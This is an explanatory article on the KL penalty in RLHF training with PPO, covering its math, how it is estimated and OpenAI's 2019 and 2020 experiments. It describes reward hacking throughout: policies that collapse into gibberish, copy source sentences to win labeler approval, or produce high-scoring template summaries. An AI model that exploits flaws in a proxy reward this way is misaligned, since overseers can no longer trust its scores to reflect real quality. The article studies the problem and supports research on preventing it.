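# The KL penalty in PPO-based RLHF: why it became the default safeguard, and how models overfit at large KL divergence

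## How the KL penalty works in a PPO training run

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Researchers collect comparisons between responses, train a second network to predict which response people will prefer, and then adjust the language model so that this network scores its responses highly. The scores only approximate what people want, and optimizing hard against them tends to produce bad text with high scores. The usual safeguard is to subtract from each score a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started from. Practitioners measure this drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and call the subtracted term the KL penalty. OpenAI researchers first paired it with the training algorithm PPO on language models in 2019. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026)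 still describes it as the most popular way to restrain RLHF.

### The three stages

The standard pipeline comes from InstructGPT, a family of instruction-following models that OpenAI built on GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the pipeline in three stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which hired labelers write good responses to prompts and the model learns to imitate them. A frozen copy of the resulting model later serves as the reference model for measuring drift.

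The next step is to train the reward model. Labelers rank four to nine responses to each prompt, and a network learns to assign a numerical score r(x,y) to a prompt x and response y. Training fits the difference between two responses' scores to the log odds that a labeler prefers one to the other, so a 2-point lead means a predicted preference of about 88 percent. Only differences between scores matter, and OpenAI's team shifted all scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero. This score is the proxy reward. The true reward is the quality it stands for, which nobody observes directly during training.

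In the last stage, the language model becomes a policy, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy starts as a copy of the supervised model. It receives a prompt and generates a response, and the reward model scores the result. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm, then raises the probability of choices that turned out better than expected and lowers that of the others. The 31,000 prompts for this stage came with no human labels, so the reward model was the only source of feedback on quality.

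Most of InstructGPT's comparison data came from supervised policies, so the reward model learned to judge text much like the reference model's. As the policy moves away from the reference model, the reward model has to score text of a kind that was rare in its training data. The InstructGPT paper says the KL penalty was added "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model".

### KL divergence

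Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) for the reference model's probability of the same response. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response and positive otherwise. If the policy always gives one particular response that the reference model gives once in a thousand tries, the divergence is log 1000, or about 6.9 nats.

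The KL divergence is averaged over the policy's own responses, so it grows large when the policy favours text that the reference model almost never produces. It grows slowly when the policy only stops producing some of the usual text. For example, if the policy drops half of the reference model's responses, by probability, and keeps the rest in proportion, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. The penalty therefore discourages strange text more strongly than a moderate loss of variety.

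### The penalized reward

PPO does not maximize r(x,y) by itself. It maximizes

r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where β, the penalty coefficient, sets the price of one nat of drift in units of reward. Averaged over the policy's responses, this is the expected proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence.

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, which lets an implementation charge each token for its own share of the drift. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) and *Back to Basics* (2024), two studies of RLHF algorithms, describe the same bookkeeping. If s_t is the prompt together with the tokens written so far, token y_t earns

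−β ( log π(y_t|s_t) − log π_ref(y_t|s_t) )

and the reward model's score arrives only with the last token. Later rewards count as much as earlier ones, so the sum over the response is exactly the penalized reward above.

With β = 0.05, a token that has probability 0.5 under the policy and 0.05 under the reference model has a log-ratio of log 10, about 2.3 nats, and receives a penalty of 0.115. A token that is half as likely under the policy as under the reference model has a negative penalty, which adds 0.035 to the reward. Individual penalties can be positive or negative, but their average over the policy's own responses cannot be negative. A response with no penalty at the start of training is penalized more as the policy makes it more likely, while its score from the reward model stays the same.

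The penalty acts on the policy through a value function, an extra network that predicts how much reward is still to come at each point in a response. Lambert points out that the network predicts reward after the KL penalty has been subtracted. The advantage is the reward that follows minus this prediction, and PPO raises a token's probability when its advantage is positive. If an odd phrase adds 0.1 to the reward model's score but incurs a KL penalty of 0.3, it lowers the total reward by 0.2, so PPO makes the phrase less likely.

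The best β depends on the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* tried values from 0.01 to 0.05 and used 0.05 for most runs. A weaker penalty of 0.0325 worked better with 70-billion-parameter reward models but did not help with smaller ones. Larger reward models may have fewer errors to exploit, which would explain this pattern, but the comparison does not isolate that cause.

### Estimating the penalty, and where to put it

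Implementations estimate the KL divergence because computing it exactly would mean summing over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. They sample responses from the policy, run both the policy and the reference model over the sampled tokens, and subtract the reference model's log-probability from the policy's. This estimate, known as k1, is correct on average but noisy. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* warns that it can even be negative, although the true KL divergence never is.

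An implementation can use the estimate in the reward, as PPO does, or add it to the loss, the function that the training software differentiates. This choice decides whether the penalty works. In the reward, k1 is a plain number that multiplies the gradient of log π(y|x), just as the reward model's score does. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that this gives the correct gradient of the KL divergence. In the loss, the software differentiates k1 itself. The reference model's term drops out because it does not depend on the policy's parameters, leaving only the gradient of log π(y|x). That gradient averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so the penalty adds noise to training without restraining the policy.

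*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) supports this with runs of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems. With a working penalty, the model reached the same reward at a lower KL divergence when β was larger. With the faulty estimate in the loss, KL divergence was highest for a given reward, whatever the value of β.

GRPO, a later algorithm that drops PPO's value function, also puts the penalty in the loss but uses a different estimate, k3. With δ = π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x), k3 equals δ − 1 − log δ. This penalty restrains the policy, but Liu and colleagues show that its gradient matches the correct one only near the reference model. For a response that the policy makes 600 times as likely as the reference model does, the correct coefficient on the gradient is log 600, about 6.4. GRPO's coefficient is 1 − 1/600, just under 1, and it can never exceed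 1.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared the options on two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, again with mathematics problems. Putting k1 in the loss made training unstable at several values of β, and putting k3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at all of them. PPO's arrangement and GRPO's both trained stably. PPO's gave better final accuracy, with an average relative gain of 4 to 19 percent at β = 0.05, depending on the model and the test. The runs checked answers against known solutions and used no reward model, so they are evidence about how the penalty affects training, but not about how well it protects against a flawed reward.

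### Two different limits

PPO has a restraint of its own, which is easy to mistake for the KL penalty. The algorithm collects a batch of responses with a snapshot of the policy, π_old, and may then take several optimization steps on that batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to keep those steps from wrecking the policy. Let ρ be the ratio π(y_t|s_t)/π_old(y_t|s_t), and let A be the advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

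min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A )

where the clip function holds ρ between 1−ε and 1+ε, and ε is typically 0.2. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 20 percent more likely than it was under the snapshot, the objective goes flat and there is nothing to gain from pushing further. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage once its probability has fallen by 20 percent.

After each batch, the current policy becomes the new snapshot, and the permitted range moves with it. A token's probability can rise by 20 percent thirteen times in a row, to more than ten times its original value, without breaking the limit. Clipping therefore limits the size of each step from the latest policy but not the total distance from the reference model. Only the KL penalty takes that distance into account, because it always compares the policy with the model from the start of training.

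The 2017 paper adds to the confusion by also testing a "KL penalty" as an alternative to clipping. That penalty measures divergence from the previous policy, in the opposite direction, and its coefficient doubles or halves to keep each update near a target size. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues obtained a normalized score of 0.82 with clipping, at best 0.74 with this penalty, and −0.39 with neither. These scores concern the stability of single updates, not the effect of a penalty toward a fixed reference model.

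Clipping often has no effect in RLHF. Lambert observes that many language-model runs take only one gradient step per batch, so ρ is still 1 when the step occurs and the limit doesn't apply. The KL penalty is then the only explicit restraint. But Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe, takes four PPO update iterations per batch for its 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, and one for its 405-billion-parameter model.

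### The policy that the penalty aims at

It is possible to work out exactly which policy maximizes the penalized reward. For one prompt, the objective is

J(π) = E[ r(x,y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over responses y drawn from π. Define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x,y) = β( log π\*(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) + log Z(x) ). Put this into the objective and the π_ref terms cancel, leaving

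J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π\* itself.

In *Lecture 10*, Lambert calls π\* the "reward-tilted reference". Under π\*, each additional β of reward multiplies a response's odds by e, about 2.7. A large β keeps π\* close to the reference model, while a small β concentrates probability on the highest-scoring responses. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, so does π\*, whatever the response's score.

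*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) uses this result to explain why the penalty is needed. Without it, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or on several if they tie, which the paper calls distribution collapse. This can happen even with a perfect reward model, because answering every request for a poem with the same best poem would earn the highest expected reward.

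With the penalty, the optimal policy π\* has the form of a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. In an example from their appendix, r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, so exp(r) is that probability. By Bayes' rule, conditioning the reference model on its text being inoffensive multiplies each text's probability by exp(r) and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives π\* with β = 1. A larger β weakens the evidence and makes the update smaller.

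Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame for RLHF, because maximizing reward without a divergence term degenerates, while a non-RL method that minimizes a divergence gets comparable results. This is a good argument that the anchor to the reference model keeps text fluent and varied, but it does not establish that the anchor protects the true reward. Their framework distinguishes having the wrong target from approximating the right one poorly, and an error in the reward model makes the target wrong. They acknowledge that a policy can exploit errors in the reward model, which is only a proxy, and that their Bayesian view offers little help in choosing β.

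Real runs may not get near π\*, because the formula describes the end point of perfect optimization and actual training stops earlier. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats stopping at a chosen KL divergence, and PPO's step limit, as implicit forms of the same restraint. It questions whether the Bayesian result carries over to them, and takes such limiting results as only suggestive of what happens in practice.

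### An example with three responses

An invented example shows what the formula implies when the reward model overrates a rare, bad response. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is bland, and the reference model gives it with probability 0.90. B is better and has probability 0.099. C is bad and has probability 0.001. The true rewards are 0, 1 and −2, respectively. The reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C a 4.

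This kind of error is easy to miss. If labelers rank nine responses sampled from the reference model, the chance that C is among them is less than 1 percent, so the comparison data would contain little to correct the score. The error also does almost no harm at the start of training, when the average proxy and true rewards are both about 0.10.

Putting these numbers into the formula for π\* gives the following policies.

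| β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.841 | 0.152 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.735 | 0.220 | 0.045 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.195 | 0.159 | 0.646 | 3.96 | 2.74 | −1.13 |

At β = 2 the policy mostly moves from A to B, a real improvement. The true reward peaks at about 0.15, near β = 1.3, with a KL divergence of roughly 0.08 nats. By β = 1 it has started to fall because C is gaining faster than B. At β = 0.5 the formula multiplies C's weight by exp(8), nearly 3,000, and C dominates. The proxy reward keeps rising down the table, so someone who looked only at that column would think the last run was the best.

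In overoptimization, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. Researchers measured this pattern directly in a 2022 experiment with a synthetic reward.

The penalty works as designed in every row. At β = 0.5, the policy gives C about 646 times the probability that the reference model does. That is a log-ratio of 6.47 nats, so the penalty is 3.24, which reduces C's score from 4 to 0.76. A and B also come out at 0.76 once their own log-ratios are counted, so the policy is optimal, and shifting probability between responses would not increase the penalized reward. The penalty trades off drift against the proxy reward, regardless of whether the drift is good. If the reward model had scored C correctly, the same β would have produced a true reward of about 0.45 at a divergence of 0.41 nats, better than any row of the table.

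β is also an indirect control. Halving it from 2 to 1 adds less than 0.2 nats of drift, and halving it again adds almost 3.8. For this reason practitioners often think in terms of a KL budget, the amount of divergence from the reference model that a run may reach or does reach, and ask what true reward they get for it. In the example the first tenth of a nat buys all the improvement there is. Real budgets are not comparable with these figures, since the divergence adds up over the tokens of a response and a long response can accumulate many nats from small changes at each step.

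### Overoptimization and ordinary overfitting

Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, distinguishes overoptimization from ordinary overfitting, although several papers describe it as overfitting to the reward model and both can be graphed as one curve rising while another turns down. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorizes its training examples, so its accuracy improves on those and worsens on held-out ones. The two curves show the same measure on different data. In overoptimization, the policy earns more proxy reward on both old and new prompts, but the proxy is not quite the right measure. Lambert's examples include long, confident responses that score well without being more helpful, and the repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

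InstructGPT's reward model showed ordinary overfitting during its training. When OpenAI's team shuffled all the labelers' comparisons into one dataset, each response appeared in several of them, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Keeping all comparisons from one prompt in the same update fixed this and improved accuracy on held-out comparisons. A held-out set was enough to reveal that problem, but it would not reveal the failure at β = 0.5 in the example, because the reward model would also give C a 4 on a fresh prompt. Detecting that failure requires a judgement from outside the reward model, which in practice means asking people to read the responses.

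## OpenAI's 2019 fine-tuning experiment: the penalty keeps text fluent

### KL control in music and dialogue

The KL penalty came to language models from work on generated music. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small neural network to predict the next note in 30,000 melodies, then used reinforcement learning to make its tunes follow rules from a composition textbook, such as staying in key and not repeating a note too often. The researchers knew that these rules didn't fully describe good music. To preserve what the network had learned from real songs, they penalized divergence from a frozen copy of the original network, an approach known in control theory as KL control. Their algorithms were variants of Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each possible next note, but the main objective was the same penalized reward as in RLHF.

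The share of notes in excessively repeated stretches fell from 63 percent to almost zero, and listeners preferred the new melodies to the original network's. In a run with the rules but no penalty, the notes drifted until the frozen copy gave them a typical probability of 0.026, the same as an even spread over the 38 possible notes. This comparison is good evidence of drift but weaker evidence that the drifted music was bad, because nobody rated those melodies and the penalty directly rewards a high probability under the frozen copy.

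A second task, writing drug-like molecules as strings of characters, gave an early sign of the penalty's limits. The reward included a chemical measure that long carbon chains push unrealistically high. The researchers saw that a model could exploit this by writing one carbon after another, so they added penalties for such strings to the reward by hand. Even with these penalties and KL control, the network produced simple, carbon-heavy molecules, and their average score for drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. Jaques and colleagues point out that carbon was already a likely character under the original network, so a policy could write a lot of it without incurring a large KL penalty.

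In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the method to chatbots. They collected about 14,000 exchanges between people and more than 40 dialogue models. Their reward combined signs of enjoyment in people's replies, such as positive sentiment and laughter, with a bonus when the chatbot asked a question. The chatbot trained without a penalty asked a question every turn, always used the maximum of 30 tokens, and produced phrases like "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, the same algorithm produced plausible and rather cheerful sentences. People who chatted with the bots rated the penalized bot's fluency 3.2 out of 7 and the other's 2.4.

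Some of that gain may be specific to the set-up. The chatbots learned from a fixed set of old conversations, and Q-learning tends to overestimate the value of words that seldom appear in such a set. Staying near the original model also corrected this error, which PPO doesn't have in the same form because it samples fresh responses. According to a footnote in the study, the trained versions drew more positive reactions from people than the chatbot did before reinforcement learning, but no higher ratings for quality.

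Jaques and colleagues also split the penalty, −log(π/π_ref), into two terms, log π_ref and −log π. The first rewards text that is likely under the reference model. The second, averaged over the policy's own samples, is the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its output is. An experiment at OpenAI later that year showed the effect of using only the entropy term.

### GPT-2 with human comparisons

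Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, combined KL control with PPO and a reward model trained on human comparisons. The policy was the 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. In two style tasks, it had to continue a book excerpt with 24 tokens of text that was either positive and happy or vividly descriptive. In two summarization tasks, it summarized a Reddit post (the TL;DR dataset) or a news article (CNN/Daily Mail) in up to 75 tokens. Labelers hired through Scale AI picked the best of four responses 5,000 times for each of the main style models and 60,000 times for each of the main summarization models. PPO then ran for 2 million episodes, each with one prompt and one response.

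In the main runs, the reference model was not trained on demonstrations of the task. For the style tasks it was GPT-2 with some further training on books, and for summaries it was plain GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" added after the text. The penalty therefore kept the policy close to ordinary writing, whereas InstructGPT's reference model would later be trained on good example answers.

The paper gives three reasons for the penalty. As an entropy bonus, it keeps the output varied. It also stops the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. In the style tasks, it was also part of the task definition. Labelers judged only the style of a continuation, so the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

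The method worked well on the style tasks. Labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to GPT-2's in 88 percent of cases for sentiment and 86 percent for descriptiveness, and training on 20,000 comparisons gave about the same result as training on 5,000. But these labelers came from the same pool as those whose choices had trained the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous" because it can't show whether the labelers' choices capture what the researchers care about.

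### Steering β toward a KL budget

The team rescaled each reward model so that its scores on the reference model's responses had mean 0 and standard deviation 1. β is therefore the penalty, in standard deviations of reward, for each nat of KL divergence from the reference model. They fixed β at 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit summaries.

A fixed β caused trouble when they wanted to compare runs. Two runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, and a difference in reward could then simply reflect a difference in drift. For the style tasks they chose a KL budget instead and let a controller adjust β after each batch:

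e_t = clip( (KL_t − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β_(t+1) = β_t · (1 + 0.1 · e_t)

If the target is 10 nats and the policy has drifted to 11, the error e_t is 0.1 and β rises by 1 percent. If the policy has drifted to 15, the clip function caps the error at 0.2 and β rises by 2 percent. When the KL divergence is below the target, β shrinks in the same way. At the maximum rate, β takes about 35 batches to double, in a run of roughly 2,000. The target was 6 nats for descriptiveness and 10 for sentiment. Ten nats spread over 24 tokens is about 0.42 per token, so a typical token is about 1.5 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model.

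Because β adjusts slowly, KL divergence can exceed the target. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes a reproduction of the style experiments from OpenAI's released code, with a starting β of 0.15 and a target of 6 nats. The reproduction closely matched the original learning curves only after its engineers copied a detail of the original optimizer, the routine that turns gradients into parameter updates. PyTorch's standard version took larger steps early in training. With that version, one seed's KL divergence reached 17.5 nats on a larger GPT-2 model, almost three times the target.

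According to Lambert, a rewrite of the widely used training library TRL later removed the controller, and practitioners went back to a small fixed β or, in much training on checkable answers, used no penalty. A controller lets researchers compare runs at the same KL divergence, but somebody still has to choose the target, and the formula doesn't measure true reward.

### Training without the penalty

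To test the penalty's effect, the OpenAI team ran the sentiment task with a known reward instead of human judgement. They trained a classifier on Amazon reviews and used its log odds that a text was positive as the reward. Without a penalty, the policy answered each of the three book excerpts shown in the paper with the same string, which included "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated such output 99.97 percent likely to be positive. This is the distribution collapse that Korbak and colleagues later described, in a case where the highest-reward response was nonsensical.

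The team then tried an entropy bonus without the KL penalty. The output became more varied and scored just as well, but it was still gibberish, full of phrases like "Love this ride instantly". The bonus rewards any variety, including nonsense. The KL penalty combines this bonus with a log π_ref term, which penalizes nonsense because the reference model assigns it low probability.

A string of 24 random tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 50,000 under the reference model, has a log probability of about −260, while an ordinary sentence of that length might have −50. At β = 0.1, the nonsense would have to score 21 units of reward higher than the sentence to be as likely under the optimal policy, but the gibberish in the experiment scored about 8 in total.

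The classifier was the exact reward in this run, so the policy wasn't exploiting mistakes in a model of human preferences. The reward didn't cover fluency. The result directly supports the team's argument that the penalty supplied coherence as part of the task. It is weaker evidence about whether the penalty keeps a learned reward model accurate.

Ziegler and colleagues also plotted reward against KL divergence for a smaller, 124-million-parameter model. Policies that moved further from the reference model got more reward but wrote less natural text. Because the reward was known, the team could estimate the best reward available at each divergence by drawing many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by exp(r/β). After 2 million episodes PPO was well short of this optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. At larger divergences the estimate became impractical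 because good enough samples were too rare. Text that the optimal policy makes 10 nats more likely is about 22,000 times rarer in the reference model's output.

PPO's reward was still rising at those larger divergences. The plot could not have shown overoptimization, though, because it showed only the training reward, and nobody measured quality separately at each point. The closest thing to such a test was a comparison of reward functions, in which labelers preferred sentiment continuations from a policy trained on human choices to those from a policy trained on the Amazon classifier 77 percent of the time. In the published samples, the classifier-trained policy wrote fluent English, but some of it resembled product reviews, such as "I love that story. You should read it again."

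### Summaries that copied the source

In summarization, the policy learned to earn reward by copying whole sentences from the source text, which was fluent but not what the researchers had intended. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the team's shorter account of the work, includes figures for GPT-2 before fine-tuning, which show how much the model changed. The table gives the share of summary sentences that appear in the source and how many of 30 summaries the researchers judged accurate.

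| Writer of the summaries | Copied, TL;DR | Copied, CNN/Daily Mail | Accurate, TL;DR | Accurate, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (reference summaries) | 1% | 3% | – | – |
| GPT-2 before training | 4% | 8% | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-2 after RLHF | 71% | 98% | 26 | 29 |
| Supervised model | 3% | 16% | 8 | 19 |
| Supervised model after RLHF | 6% | 30% | 11 | 20 |

A sentence copied from an article is usually true. Labelers had instructions to mark down inaccurate summaries, but none about copying. Most of GPT-2's own summaries contained invented facts, so the copied ones stood out as accurate and the training reinforced them. The policy also copied selectively. It began 28 percent of its Reddit summaries with the post's first three words, but almost never did so when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hello".

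Accuracy only partly explains why labelers preferred copied summaries. They chose them over human-written ones in 96 percent of cases on TL;DR and 84 percent on CNN/Daily Mail, although the researchers found the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the main point. They even slightly preferred summaries that just copied the first three sentences of the text over those from the trained policy. OpenAI suspected that labelers were saving time with the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". When the researchers labeled samples themselves, they agreed with one another on the best of four responses about 60 percent of the time, and with the labelers less than half the time.

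So the reward model had learned the labelers' preferences fairly well, and the problem was the preferences themselves. The KL penalty is meant to keep a policy where its reward model is valid. The summarization runs had a second protection against the policy moving beyond that range, because the team collected new comparisons throughout training and retrained the reward model 19 times on the policy's latest output. Fresh labels keep a reward model up to date as the policy changes, but here they reflected the same preference for copying. Collecting labels so quickly also made it harder to catch careless labelers.

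The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the team was able to do few repeated runs with human labelers. It attributed some odd results to noise, such as a 60,000-comparison model that beat the 30,000-comparison one only 40 percent of the time on TL;DR. Hugging Face's engineers closely reproduced the style results but had trouble reproducing the copying. In their summarization run, the reward rose, but the policy seemed to overfit in some other way.

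### The sign-flip bug

A code change reversed the sign of the reward in one of the team's overnight runs. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy optimized for negative sentiment while still producing natural English. The team had instructed labelers to treat sexually explicit or offensive continuations as strongly negative, so explicit text had some of the lowest scores. The policy soon produced only explicit text, even when given an innocent excerpt.

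OpenAI never published the faulty code. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script by two writers who go by Jai and Writer, offers a plausible reconstruction in which one inverted variable affected the calculation in two places. The correct total is r − β log(π/π_ref). Reversing the whole total gives −r + β log(π/π_ref), which rewards the policy for moving away from normal text. Reversing the penalty again, but not the reward, gives −r − β log(π/π_ref), so the penalty works as intended but the reward is still reversed.

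The labelers could not fix the problem by rating the output badly, because low ratings trained the reward model to recognize more precisely what people disliked, and the reversed sign meant the language model was trained to produce it. The researchers were asleep and found the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving labelers something like the cord that lets any worker in a Toyota factory stop the production line.

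### Why the penalty allowed both

The optimal policy π\*, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, accounts for the copying as well as the bug. Take two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt and divide their probabilities. The rescaling factor cancels, leaving

π\*(y₁|x) / π\*(y₂|x) = [ π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ] · exp( (r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)) / β )

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a study of reward hacking in image generators, states this as a proposition and explains its consequence. If the reference model gives the two responses equal probability, the first factor is 1, so the policy favours the one with the higher proxy reward, even if that response is worse.

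Few pairs of responses have exactly equal rewards, and small differences in reward can outweigh large differences in probability. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of one standard deviation multiplies a response's odds over the other by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. At β = 0.03, the factor is about 3 × 10¹⁴. A real run may stop well short of these odds, as the sentiment experiment showed, but training pushes the model toward them.

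The KL penalty for copying was small. About 8 percent of the sentences in GPT-2's news summaries were already copies, so a policy that copied every sentence would add roughly log(1/0.08), or 2.5 nats, of KL divergence per sentence. At β = 0.1, the penalty for a three-sentence summary would be about 0.75 standard deviations of reward. The same calculation for Reddit posts gives 0.3 at β = 0.03. These rough estimates treat all prompts alike and are probably too low, but they suggest that copying didn't have to raise the reward by much to outweigh the penalty. The size of the penalty didn't alone determine how much the models copied, since Reddit summaries contained less copying despite the smaller penalty.

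In the run with the bug, the difference in rewards changes sign, so the policy favours whichever of two continuations people would rate lower when both are equally likely under the reference model. Explicit passages are rarer than ordinary prose, but they are still recognizable writing and far more likely under that model than random tokens. The penalty could therefore rule out gibberish while still allowing explicit passages.

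A larger β would have reduced the copying, but it would also have weakened everything else the model learned from the reward, so the fix had to come from the labels. Ziegler and colleagues thought data quality was the main limit on their results, and planned to collect comparisons in large batches between training runs, which would leave time to check the labelers' work.

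## OpenAI's 2020 summarization experiment: overfitting measured by human judges

OpenAI's team followed its 2019 work on Reddit summaries with larger models and more careful labeling. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained policies that drifted different distances from the reference model and asked people to judge the summaries from each one. The earlier work had not included this test.

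### Reddit summaries with better labels

The task was to summarize a Reddit post in fewer than 48 tokens for a reader who would not see the post. The policies used the GPT-3 architecture and had 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters. Before PPO, the team fine-tuned each model on human-written summaries of about 117,000 posts, and the fine-tuned model served as the reference for the KL penalty.

The main runs used β = 0.05 and lasted 1 million episodes. At this β, the penalty for 20 nats of KL divergence cancels a one-point lead in reward. A one-point lead corresponds to a predicted 73 percent chance that the higher-scoring summary is preferred.

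The paper gives two purposes for the penalty, both already given in 2019: to keep the output varied and to keep it close to the text the reward model was trained on. The penalty was not also needed to keep the text coherent, as it had been in the style tasks, because the labelers judged the whole summary, including its clarity and accuracy.

To avoid a repeat of the copying problem, the team collected comparisons in large batches, trained about 80 contractors, and gave them regular feedback. On a subset of comparisons, the labelers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy copied slightly less than the supervised model it started from. About 46 percent of the word pairs in its summaries matched the post in order, compared with 49 percent for the supervised model. Better labeling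 was probably much of the reason the copying problem did not recur, although the models and the reference model had changed too.

Labelers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a supervised model ten times its size. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a shorter account of the project, reports 70 percent for the larger policy, or 65 percent after adjusting for length. The policies had learned to write summaries as long as the limit allowed.

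### Preference rises, then falls

For the central test, the team used PPO to train policies against an earlier reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, at a range of β values. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. The paper plots how often labelers preferred the policy's summaries alongside how often the reward model predicted they would.

Light optimization improved the summaries. As the penalty weakened and the policies drifted further, the labelers' preference for the summaries fell short of what the reward model predicted, then declined. Eventually the reward model became "anti-correlated with human preferences", so people liked the policies with higher predicted scores less. Stiennon and colleagues call this overfitting; it is also known as overoptimization.

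The judges came from the same pool of labelers whose choices had trained the reward model. This overlap weakened the evidence of success in 2019, but here it makes the decline more convincing, because the policy was supposed to satisfy these labelers' preferences and they still came to rate its summaries lower.

The most heavily optimized policy reached a KL divergence of about 250 nats. Three other runs against the same reward model ended at 3.8 nats with β = 0.10, 9.4 nats with β = 0.07, and 19 nats with β = 0.05. The final policies, trained against newer reward models with β = 0.05, ended at 18 nats for the smaller model and 14 for the larger one. Spread over 48 tokens, a divergence of 18 nats makes a typical token about 1.5 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, while 250 nats makes it about 180 times as likely.

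The 250-nat policy must have been trained with a much weaker penalty than the main runs. At β = 0.05, the penalty would have subtracted 12.5 points from its reward. To offset that, its summaries would have had to score 12.5 points higher on the reward model than the supervised model's, which corresponds to odds of roughly 270,000 to 1 that they would be preferred.

OpenAI also reports that the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of human-written summaries. Quality therefore peaked near the top of the range of scores for human-written summaries, and optimizing for still higher scores made the text worse.

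The experiment covers only one task, one early reward model and a handful of penalty strengths, so it is a limited basis for generalizing. The team did not publish the same PPO test for its final reward models, and a better reward model might move the peak. Because human judgements are expensive, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) later replaced the judges with a large reward model and fitted curves to many more points.

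The team controlled how far policies drifted by changing β, so the experiment shows that a strong enough penalty prevents the decline. It does not compare the penalty with stopping a run earlier at the same KL divergence.

### Summaries from the overoptimized policy

OpenAI's shorter account shows one post summarized at three strengths of optimization. The post's writer is a 28-year-old man who wants to take up gymnastics and wonders whether he is too old to start. The supervised model's summary is clear but misspells "gymnast". At a KL divergence of 9 nats, the summary is smoother, but the question of whether he is too old oddly includes "given I live in San Jose CA". At 260 nats, the summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", followed by a complaint about damage to his fitness and a demand for a change of policy. The post describes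 no stubbornness and gives no logistical reasons for waiting.

The paper prints eight summaries from the policy at about 250 nats, and they all follow the same template. Somebody behaves badly, usually "stubbornly", despite an attempt at compromise or some other reason to behave better. The behavior is "negatively effecting" two areas of life. The summary ends with a plea such as "pls halp", usually after swearing. The policy uses this template for posts about a broken fridge, an unpaid share of the rent and questions about old scars.

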